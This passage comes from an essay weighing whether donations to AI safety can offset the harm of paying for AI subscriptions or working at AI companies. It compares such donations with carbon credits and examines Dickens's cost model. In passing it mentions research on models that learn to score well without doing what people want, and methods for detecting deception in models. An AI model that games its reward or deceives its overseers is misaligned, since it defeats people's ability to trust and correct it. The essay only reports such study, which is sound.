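Baras thinks the first premise is false in practice. Burning coal or oil releases carbon that would otherwise have stayed underground for 100 to 200 million years on average, whereas a tree rots and releases most of its carbon within a century or so. He considers this difference the most serious objection to offsets. People also tend to count only their direct emissions. A professor who flies to conferences encourages colleagues to fly too, which especially worries Baras, an ethics professor himself.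 But he accepts that people could in principle overcome such problems by buying more offsets. If those offsets fully compensate for the emissions, his case depends on the objections to the second premise.

One of these objections is about risk. Someone who emits nothing can usually be sure of adding nothing to the atmosphere, but someone who offsets depends on the project working. Baras draws on the philosopher Lara Buchak, who argues that it is unfair to take chances with other people's safety as if everyone were willing to gamble, so climate decisions should give extra weight to bad outcomes. Suppose a safety donation has an even chance of working and otherwise does nothing. To balance the harm on average, a donation that works must remove twice the danger the subscriber added. If the bad outcome gets three-quarters of the weight, it must remove four times the danger added.

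Another objection is that offsetting still involves a person in harm. Baras imagines that many people are secretly adding toxin to a supply of drinking water, and that he can either add some and then extract the same amount, or stay out of it. He thinks it is significantly better to stay out, even though the water ends up the same, because adding toxin involves him in a harmful scheme. Garrett Cullity objected that carbon, unlike a toxin, usually comes from activities that benefit people, and that small amounts may do nearly as much good as harm. Baras answers by imagining a reservoir where two in three carrots make the water more toxic and one in three makes it less so. He thinks people who know this should treat carrots just like toxin. By the same reasoning, an engineer who expects her company's work to make a catastrophe more likely on balance would still be involved in harm, even if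 some of the company's models do good.

Baras agrees that a significant cut in total emissions would outweigh involvement. To show that involvement can still decide close cases, he imagines that he could buy a private jet that somebody else would otherwise buy and fly, emitting slightly less than he would. He thinks buying it would be wrong. But in his example, buying the jet also raises total emissions, so someone who cared only about the net result would agree with him. The example would support his view only if the other buyer were going to emit slightly more than he would. An engineer could defend staying in her job in a similar way, by saying that a slightly more reckless person would replace her. Baras would presumably tell her to leave, but anyone who cares mainly about the people at risk could reasonably disagree.

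Baras also gives less credit for paying people to do what they already ought to do, much as Barry and Cullity do in the case where Meg pays Ned to cancel his boat trip. He adds a test, which is whether the offsetter owes compensation. If Baras adds toxin and extracts it, he thinks he owes nothing to the people who later fall ill, though he should feel guilty. If he adds toxin and pays another polluter to stop, he thinks he should help compensate them. An engineer who pays for safety tests that a rival company ought to have run would be in the same position as someone who pays another polluter to stop.

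Baras concludes that people should offset the emissions they cause, but that avoiding emissions is better. He also believes that people are obliged to make significant cuts without relying on offsets, but his arguments support this claim less strongly. He says that the net effect matters more than risk or involvement, so when an offset reliably cancels the harm, there is still a reason to prefer abstaining, but a strong enough benefit could outweigh it. A subscriber might get such a benefit from using an AI service to run a clinic, but probably not from using it to write birthday poems.

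### What share of a salary makes the job acceptable?

The person who suggested offsets on LessWrong wanted to work out what percentage of their salary an AI company employee would have to donate to balance the effects of their work. The participant who had compared this to offsetting murder objected to the whole approach, saying that people should generally think of economic-style reasoning as a way of subverting moral obligations. Asking for the percentage assumes that some percentage would be enough. The proposer was sympathetic to the objection, but thought economic reasoning was good in many places and wanted to know when it was appropriate.

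The objection that this reasoning is economic depends on what duty an engineer has, which the objection doesn't establish. If she has a duty not to work on capabilities at all, calculating a percentage distracts her from it. If her duty is only to leave nobody in greater danger, she needs some such calculation to tell whether she has met it.

The objection is stronger as a warning against letting people price their own offsets. An AI engineer who estimates the harm she does gains by underestimating it. If she puts the harm from a year of her work at $10,000 when the true figure is $100,000, she keeps $90,000 that she ought to have given away. An airline passenger can at least look up emissions per kilometre calculated by someone else.

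Another participant worried more about how a high salary affects an employee's judgement, and suggested a commitment to "burn" nearly everything she earns above about $100,000 by giving it to a random ineffective charity. Someone who donates to organisations she believes in still has a motive to keep earning and to do whatever the company asks.

Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year, ignoring taxes. If she gives $200,000 to a safety organisation she admires, that organisation would lose $200,000 a year if she resigned, and her manager can still tempt her with a raise. If she gives the money to a charity she doesn't care about, her pay gives her little more reason to stay than a $100,000 salary would. Donating company shares, as many Anthropic employees have pledged to do, could strengthen the motive to stay loyal, because the charities receive more if the company becomes more valuable.

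Burning the money makes it easier for her to refuse or resign, but it does almost nothing for the people her work endangers. It therefore suits someone whose main contribution is her willingness to object, such as a safety researcher who may have to tell her managers to delay a model. An engineer who needs to make up for her capabilities work can't afford to burn $200,000 a year. She could reduce the conflict between donating and being free to leave by donating from her savings in advance, so that the organisation would already have the money if she resigned.

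## Whether a safety donation counteracts acceleration, and what it would cost

An engineer could answer every objection so far and still offset nothing, because her donation might not make anyone safer. People who buy carbon credits run the same risk. Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025), in *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?*, explain the usual tests of a credit using the example of a landowner who is paid not to cut down his trees. If he would have kept the trees anyway, the payment fails the test of *additionality*. If the timber company fells somebody else's trees instead, the emissions have only moved, which is called *leakage*. If a wildfire later burns the forest, the benefit is lost, so the credit lacks *permanence*. *Double counting* occurs when two parties claim the same reduction, as when the buyer and the landowner's country both count it towards their targets.

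### How carbon credits have performed

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. They accepted only studies that compared a project with a credible alternative, such as similar forests outside the scheme. The projects they covered had earned 972 million credits, about a fifth of the world's total. They estimated that 812 million of these did not represent real reductions, so only about one credit in six did what the buyer paid for. The results varied widely by type of project:

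| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cooking stoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | no significant reduction |
| Better forest management in the United States | no significant reduction |

Probst and colleagues counted the last two types as zero, but a study can miss a small effect, so the true share could be a little higher. It could also be lower, because they did not check whether the reductions lasted or whether anyone had counted them twice.

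Many projects failed because the credits paid for things that would have happened anyway. In China, wind farms that received money from credits were no less profitable than those that did not, which suggests investors would have built them without the credits. In the United States, a forest owner could earn credits for having more carbon per hectare than the regional average. The owners who joined had already been cutting fewer trees than average for decades, so many of them could collect the money without changing anything.

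The stove projects had a different problem. In one trial in India, researchers gave efficient stoves to 96 households chosen at random from 187. These households burned about as much wood as the others. Four in ten kept using the old stove, and some may have cooked larger meals on the new one.

Romm and colleagues report that leakage from forest projects is often above 70 per cent and sometimes above 100 per cent, in which case the project increases emissions. California's scheme assumes 20 per cent. Some factories produced more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it. Romm and colleagues blame the market's incentives. Every credit officially counts as one tonne, so buyers choose cheap ones, and project developers choose and pay the firms that check their claims. Lezak says in *Carbon offsets have failed for 25 years* (2025), a statement about the review from Oxford's Smith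 School, that almost everything has failed so far. Romm and colleagues want to phase out most credits except those for permanent removal.

A later study of forests gives a less bleak picture of the projects themselves. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects and found that the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evidence justified. But four in five did protect some forest, according to the University of Cambridge, and nine large projects accounted for much of the excess. A member of the team argues in *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world* that forest credits, at $5 to $15 a tonne, are still cheap even if the claims are ten times too high. Each tonne of emissions actually avoided would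 then cost $50 to $150, compared with the $500 a tonne charged by a company that removes carbon dioxide from the air in Iceland.

So a forest project can be a good use of money and still be a poor offset. Nikita could buy ten times as many credits to make up for the average exaggeration, but if she happened to choose a project that saved no trees, the extra credits would achieve nothing.

### AI risk has no tonne

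Evaluators could discover all this because they could count tonnes of carbon and compare the projects with other forests. Even then, two research teams that examined the same 26 forest projects disagreed, with one finding that 10.5 per cent of the credits were real and the other finding 18.5 per cent.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if a safety organisation had not received a grant, and the absence of a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the grant had worked. If the risk of catastrophe were 1 per cent a year and a research programme cut it to 0.5 per cent, the chance of going ten years without a catastrophe would rise from about 90 per cent to 95 per cent. Ten safe years would therefore be only slightly more likely if the programme had worked than if it had done nothing.

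Donors must rely on indirect signs, such as whether AI companies use a new testing method or a government adopts a proposal. When people on LessWrong discussed offsets for employees of AI companies, one participant objected that promising money to "safety causes" does not limit what the money does. It could speed up AI, or make future systems easier or harder to control. Donors then learn no more from the word "safety" on a receipt than buyers of carbon credits learn from the word "tonne", and they may learn less, because independent researchers can at least check the trees behind a carbon credit.

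### Would another funder have paid?

Ladish, the ChatGPT subscriber who offset two years of fees in 2023, split the $480 equally between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, and GovAI, which works on regulation that might give safety researchers more time. *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* reports that MIRI's staff had told Ladish they could use more money but were not very short of it. Ladish suspected that GovAI was in a similar position but had not asked.

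If an organisation needs $1 million and a large foundation will cover whatever small donors do not, a $240 gift saves the foundation that amount and adds nothing to the organisation's budget. The effect depends on what the foundation does with the money. If it pays for another safety project that does half as much good per dollar, the donor has bought half as much safety as she thinks. If it spends the money on malaria, she has done some good but has not offset her AI subscription.

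Some people who have debated whether to cancel ChatGPT think small donors can do little, because a large foundation already funds the best projects and the field needs skilled people more than money. Others doubt this because AI companies spend so much more than safety organisations. But a donor can't tell from that gap what her next $240 will buy. She would do better to ask an organisation what it would cut if it lost its small donors.

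It also matters whether the donor would have given the money anyway. In *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, Dickens (2025) says he gave a lot to AI safety the previous year without thinking of it as an offset. He now plans to give an extra $240 a year to match his Claude subscription. If he took that $240 out of his usual donation, he would only be relabelling part of it.

### When safety research speeds up AI

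Safety research, like a logging ban, can leak by increasing the danger elsewhere. The usual example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. This training can make a model refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more useful and so easier to sell.

People discussing the pledge disagreed about whether RLHF had been worth it. One complained that its inventors had presented it as safety work and that it had greatly sped up the race between companies, and said the same of the idea of a "helpful, honest, harmless" assistant. Another replied that nobody could have made real progress on safety without seeing how powerful systems work and how developers train them. This person argued that future safety methods will also improve capabilities, and that researchers who refuse to do anything that might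 speed up AI will have no influence on how it turns out.

The critic agreed that the two kinds of work are hard to separate, but concluded that society should slow both. The dispute is partly about how long companies would have taken to make their models useful without RLHF. If they would have found another way within a few months, RLHF sped them up very little, but if it saved them years, the leakage was large. Neither side offered evidence on this.

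The researcher who proposed the pledge took a position between these two. He said that his pledge would have barred him from improving RLHF, and that he had avoided doing so during his five years at OpenAI. He instead studied how RLHF fails when a model learns to score well without doing what people want. That seems less likely to speed up AI, although a company that understands this failure can also build a better product.

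He also said, in 2026, that some safety work does more good than harm but that the average safety work at AI companies is probably bad. Another participant guessed that the safety community's overall effect had been negative. These are opinions from people who know the field, not measurements, but they should worry a donor who assumes that any safety research counteracts acceleration.

Leakage changes how much she has to give. If a $100 grant removes 10 units of danger but speeds up AI enough to add 4, the net reduction is 6 units, and she needs to give about $167 to get the 10 she wanted. If the grant adds 12 units, it increases danger by 2 on balance, and giving more increases it further. Cripps's advice to overestimate how much offsetting one needs therefore works only when the method does some good on balance.

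### Results that last and gifts that two people claim

Planted trees can burn, and few tree-planting organisations report checking on them. Romm and colleagues cite a review of 174 such organisations, in which only 18 per cent mentioned any monitoring after planting and only eight organisations discussed how many trees survived.

Safety work can also stop being effective. A method for detecting deception in today's models may fail when developers change how they train them, and a government can repeal a law. If safety depends heavily on the details of each system, as RLHF's defenders argue, then research on old systems may not protect anyone for long. A donor could ask whether anyone still uses the work her organisation paid for three years ago.

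The benefit of a safety donation has to last only as long as the added danger does, not for centuries, as carbon storage may have to. If a subscription leads companies to release a dangerous model sooner, protection that works when they release it may be enough, even if it is useless ten years later, but protection that expires before the release would not offset the danger.

Double counting is most likely where employers match donations. If an engineer gives $10,000 in shares and her company adds $10,000, the safety organisation receives $20,000. She might claim the full $20,000 as an offset for her work because the company would not have given its half without her. If the company also claims $20,000 as an offset for its new model, together they have claimed $40,000 in offsets for $20,000 in donations. They could agree to claim $10,000 each, but people who calculate their offsets privately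 rarely make such an agreement.

### Paying to slow AI down

Dickens suspects that even 100 times as much spending on technical research would not cancel the harm AI companies do. He is more hopeful if some of the money goes to policy and advocacy, or to projects where $1 leads companies to spend another $10 on safety.

A campaign for slower development counts as forestalling, which Barry and Cullity think typically cannot excuse the donor's own contribution. The campaign could still reduce the danger. One participant in the discussion of the pledge thinks extra time would let society build defences, such as legal liability for what algorithms do, and cites nuclear power as evidence that public pressure can hold back a technology.

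Such campaigns can leak too. If one company slows down, its customers, investors and researchers may go to a rival, as timber companies move to another forest. A rule that covers every major company would leak less, but a small donor is less likely to determine whether it passes. The slowdown may also be temporary. A company that spends a six-month pause buying chips and preparing its next training run may later make up some of the lost time.

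Another participant feared that pressure on AI researchers would drive away those who worry about the danger and leave the rest. The participant guessed that this might slow development by 1 per cent and reduce the field's awareness of risk by 10 per cent. Greater public alarm could also lead governments to race or sabotage each other. These fears apply less to some campaigns, such as one for independent testing of new models, which would not drive many worried researchers out of the field.

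Research is easier to buy in small amounts than campaigning, because $500 can pay for a few hours of somebody's time. A campaign may have no effect until a law passes, and then have a very large one. The campaign could still have a higher expected benefit, but a donation to it will most likely change nothing.

### Making the same mistake twice

Safety researchers at AI companies have a particular reason to be careful about where they donate. One critic of employee offsets argued that a safety researcher who gives her salary to similar safety work adds to any harm she is doing, because if she is wrong about what makes AI safer, the organisation she funds is probably wrong too.

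Suppose she thinks it equally likely that her approach to safety works and that it only helps her company build dangerous systems sooner. The table gives invented figures for the danger she removes (plus) or adds (minus):

| | Approach works | Approach backfires | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does the job | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| She also donates to similar work | +15 | −15 | 0 |
| She also donates to a group that helps only if she is wrong | +10 | −5 | +2.5 |

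The donation to similar work adds to the harm if her job is harmful, and does good only if she has no harm to offset. The other donation might pay for outside monitoring of her company, which matters far more if the company's safety work fails than if it succeeds. The critic thought offsets could work if donors hedged against their own mistakes in this way.

The objection is weaker against an engineer who works only on capabilities. She already believes her work does harm, so her donation does not depend on the same theory as her job. But the objection could still apply if she chose to fund an organisation because it shared her company's outlook, such as the belief that careful people should build powerful AI before careless people do.

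### If a careful company makes AI safer

Some people think paying the right AI company reduces the danger, so a subscriber has nothing to offset. Dickens considers this argument for Anthropic, which he calls the least unsafe of the AI companies. If someone will build superintelligence anyway, it may be better for Anthropic to do it first. He still suspects that speeding up Anthropic is bad, but he is not confident.

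In an early draft, Dickens also suggested that paying a company might be good if it spent some of the money on safety research. He later rejected this because faster progress does harm and he saw no strong reason to expect extra revenue to increase total safety spending.

A reader of Ladish's post argued that steady income from customers might make OpenAI less dependent on impatient investors and so less reckless, but doubted that customers could replace those investors. That doubt looks justified, because OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to financial statements that became public in June 2026, so it still needed a great deal of money from investors.

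A customer who moves her $20 a month from a careless company to a careful one has a better case than someone who starts a new subscription. The industry's total revenue stays the same, and more of it goes to the company she trusts. But this reduces the harm she does instead of offsetting it, and it fails if the careless company responds by taking more risks to catch up.

For employees, the equivalent argument is that a worried researcher who resigns will be replaced by someone slightly less skilled and much less worried. An opponent in the discussion of the pledge replied that the researcher could put the same effort into opposing the company from outside, and thought Daniel Kokotajlo had done more good by leaving OpenAI than he could have by staying. The harm of a job is therefore hard to estimate, because it depends on who would otherwise do the work and what the employee would otherwise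 do.

A more basic disagreement is whether faster progress is harmful at all. Bostrom and Barnett defend it because it would benefit people alive now, while RLHF's defenders think researchers learn about safety mainly from powerful systems. A subscriber who takes these arguments seriously can still offset the harm she expects. If she thinks her subscription has a 70 per cent chance of adding 10 units of danger and a 30 per cent chance of removing 5, it adds 5.5 units on average, so she needs about half the offset she would need if she were certain it added 10.

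### What Dickens's model counts

Dickens makes the most explicit attempt to price the offset for a subscription. He first estimates how much $1 of revenue adds to the company's valuation, which is what investors think the company is worth. A typical startup in 2025 was valued at seven times its annual revenue, so he supposes that $1 of revenue adds about $7. Companies then raise between 5 and 20 per cent of their valuation from investors and spend it. At 10 per cent, the extra $7 leads to $0.70 of extra spending.

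Dickens estimates that AI companies will spend $66 billion in 2026, so the $0.70 is about one part in 94 billion, and the donor has to cancel the same share of the industry's harm. He thinks the safety community spends between $30 million and $100 million a year and that cancelling all of the harm would take 10 to 100 times as much, or $0.3 billion to $10 billion.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
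|---|---|---|
| Extra spending from $1 of revenue | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| Industry spending in a year | $66 billion | $66 billion |
| Cost of offsetting all of it | $0.3 billion | $10 billion |
| Donation needed for $1 of subscription | $0.003 | $0.11 |

On these figures, someone who pays $240 a year would need to donate between $0.76 and about $25.

The calculation uses only the share of the harm from AI companies that a subscription causes and the cost of cancelling all of that harm. It does not use the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, so someone who puts that at 1 per cent could get the same answer as someone who puts it at 50 per cent. Broome's emitter did not need to know the harm either and could look up the price of removing a tonne, but Dickens admits that he has no clue what it would cost to cancel the harm from AI companies.

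He also concedes that the model assumes enough money could make AI safe, which he calls clearly false but useful for the calculation. He acknowledges that it assumes a donor's dollar does as much good as the average dollar spent on safety, when it might do more or less. He remains undecided about whether offsetting makes moral sense.

The model also omits leakage within the donation. If a third of the benefit of safety research disappears because the research speeds up AI, every figure in the bottom row rises by half. The calculation also treats harm as proportional to spending, so a dollar spent on electricity to answer customers' questions counts as much as a dollar spent on training a more powerful model.

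### Why the average is so much higher

Dickens's full model gives a median offset cost of $0.06 per $1 of subscription and a mean of $0.87. The mean is much higher because a few of the possible costs are very large. For example, a 95% chance that the offset cost $0.06 and a 5% chance that it cost just over $16 would give a mean of $0.87.

He ran the calculation in Squiggle, a programming language that works with ranges instead of single numbers. Multiplying several uncertain quantities tends to produce such a lopsided result, because a few combinations in which every quantity is high pull up the mean. If the possible costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one in eight chance that the true cost is above $0.87, and a one in twenty chance that it is above $2.70.

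Taking the middle of each range in the simple version gives only about $0.02. The median of $0.06 would follow if $1 of revenue added $23 to a company's valuation instead of $7. That is plausible, since Dickens notes that investors had recently valued Anthropic at 36 times its revenue. He attributes most of the gap between that multiple and an ordinary startup's to hopes for future products, which an extra subscription today may do little to raise.

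A donor should give the mean to account for uncertainty about revenue. For uncertainty about how well safety money works, the mean is too cautious if she wants only to do as much good as harm on average. Suppose cancelling the whole industry's harm is equally likely to cost $0.3 billion or $10 billion, and the harm is the same in both cases. The average of the two donations in the table is about $0.05. But if she gives only $0.006, she cancels nearly twice her harm in the first case and about 6 per cent of it in the second, so on average she cancels all of it.

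This follows from the arithmetic, but the tiny donation has an even chance of leaving 94 per cent of her harm in place, which is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to be sure of harming nobody. Giving $0.11 would offset her harm in both cases. The smaller gift would seem to meet Barry and Cullity's standard, which concerns the risk people face on the available evidence, but someone who cares about the chance of failing should give more.

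### Checking the spending figures

Dickens based his estimate of industry spending on what OpenAI ($40 billion), Anthropic ($13 billion) and xAI (perhaps $10 billion) raised in 2025. He assumed these companies accounted for half of the industry's spending and that the money would last 18 months. Those assumptions give $84 billion a year, not his $66 billion. The correction slightly lowers the range for each $1 of subscription, to between $0.0025 and $0.08.

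Even $84 billion looks too low. Dickens's method implies that OpenAI would spend about $27 billion in 2026, but OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025. If the rest of the industry exceeded his estimate by the same proportion, total spending was about $107 billion in 2025, and spending would have to fall in 2026 to match his figure. One reason for the gap is that the method counts only money from investors, but companies also spend their revenue.

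Putting $107 billion into the model lowers the range again, to between $0.002 and $0.07, because each subscriber is responsible for a smaller share of the total. But the total harm has probably grown too, and with it the cost of cancelling it, so higher spending alone doesn't show that a subscription has become cheaper to offset. If that cost grows in proportion to spending, the donation stays the same. Anyone who updates the spending figure therefore also has to reconsider the estimate of $0.3 billion to $10 billion for cancelling the harm.

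The extra spending also excludes the subscription fee. If the company can spend the full $1 on new models as well as the $0.70 it raises from investors, the original range rises to between $0.008 and $0.26. This range is too high for many customers, because the company must spend some of their fee on answering their questions. Analysts who studied one AI platform estimated that a user who consumes a quarter of her allowance costs the company more than she pays.

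A heavy user might therefore leave the company with less cash for research. But she would still add to the revenue and customer numbers it shows investors, which is how a subscription does harm in Dickens's model, so she should not count on her heavy use as an offset.

### Matching the fee or giving up a salary

Dickens's mean estimate was $0.87 for every $1 he spends on Claude, which he rounded up to $1. Ladish had chosen the same ratio two years earlier without a quantitative model, calling it a natural point for people to agree on. He doubted that rough calculations of the harm would be much use. By Dickens's estimates, offsetting Ladish's $480 would cost about $29 at the median or $418 at the mean. Those estimates are for a later year, but they suggest that Ladish's gifts were generous if the money reached useful work.

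Ladish also had a reason for giving that does not depend on the amount. A public commitment to offset shows other people that the donor cares enough about the danger to spend money on it, which may help them act together. This signal can be useful even if the donation cancels only part of the harm, but then some of the benefit comes from the signal, while the word "offset" implies that it comes from the money. Ladish did not want people who worry about AI to stop using it, because that would put them at a disadvantage in research and policy.

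Estimates for employees vary even more. The person who suggested in 2026 that they all give 10 per cent of their pay to safety asked whether offsetting each employee's work would take closer to 1 per cent or 200 per cent. Another participant in the discussion guessed around 100 per cent on average, with large differences between jobs.

That guess was based on the view that a unit of safety work probably does 20 times as much good as a unit of capabilities work does harm, but that safety work is hard to buy with money. If an engineer could buy safety work as easily as her company buys her labour, 5 per cent of her salary would be enough. A figure of 100 per cent implies that her money buys only a twentieth as much safety work as it would in that case.

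Dickens's numbers give a lower figure. If an engineer's share of the harm matches her share of the industry's $66 billion, offsetting it would cost between 0.5 and 15 per cent of her salary, or $1,400 to $45,000 on a salary of $300,000. For the guess of 100 per cent to be right, cancelling the whole industry's harm would have to cost $66 billion a year, more than six times his highest estimate. But companies hire engineers they expect to contribute more than they cost. If her work speeds up AI three times as much as the average $300,000 of spending, the top of the range rises to $135,000. If the company would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, the figure could be far lower.

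She could still live well if offsetting her work took 10 per cent of her salary, but if it took 100 per cent, she would have to live on savings or somebody else's income and would no longer have a financial reason to take the job.
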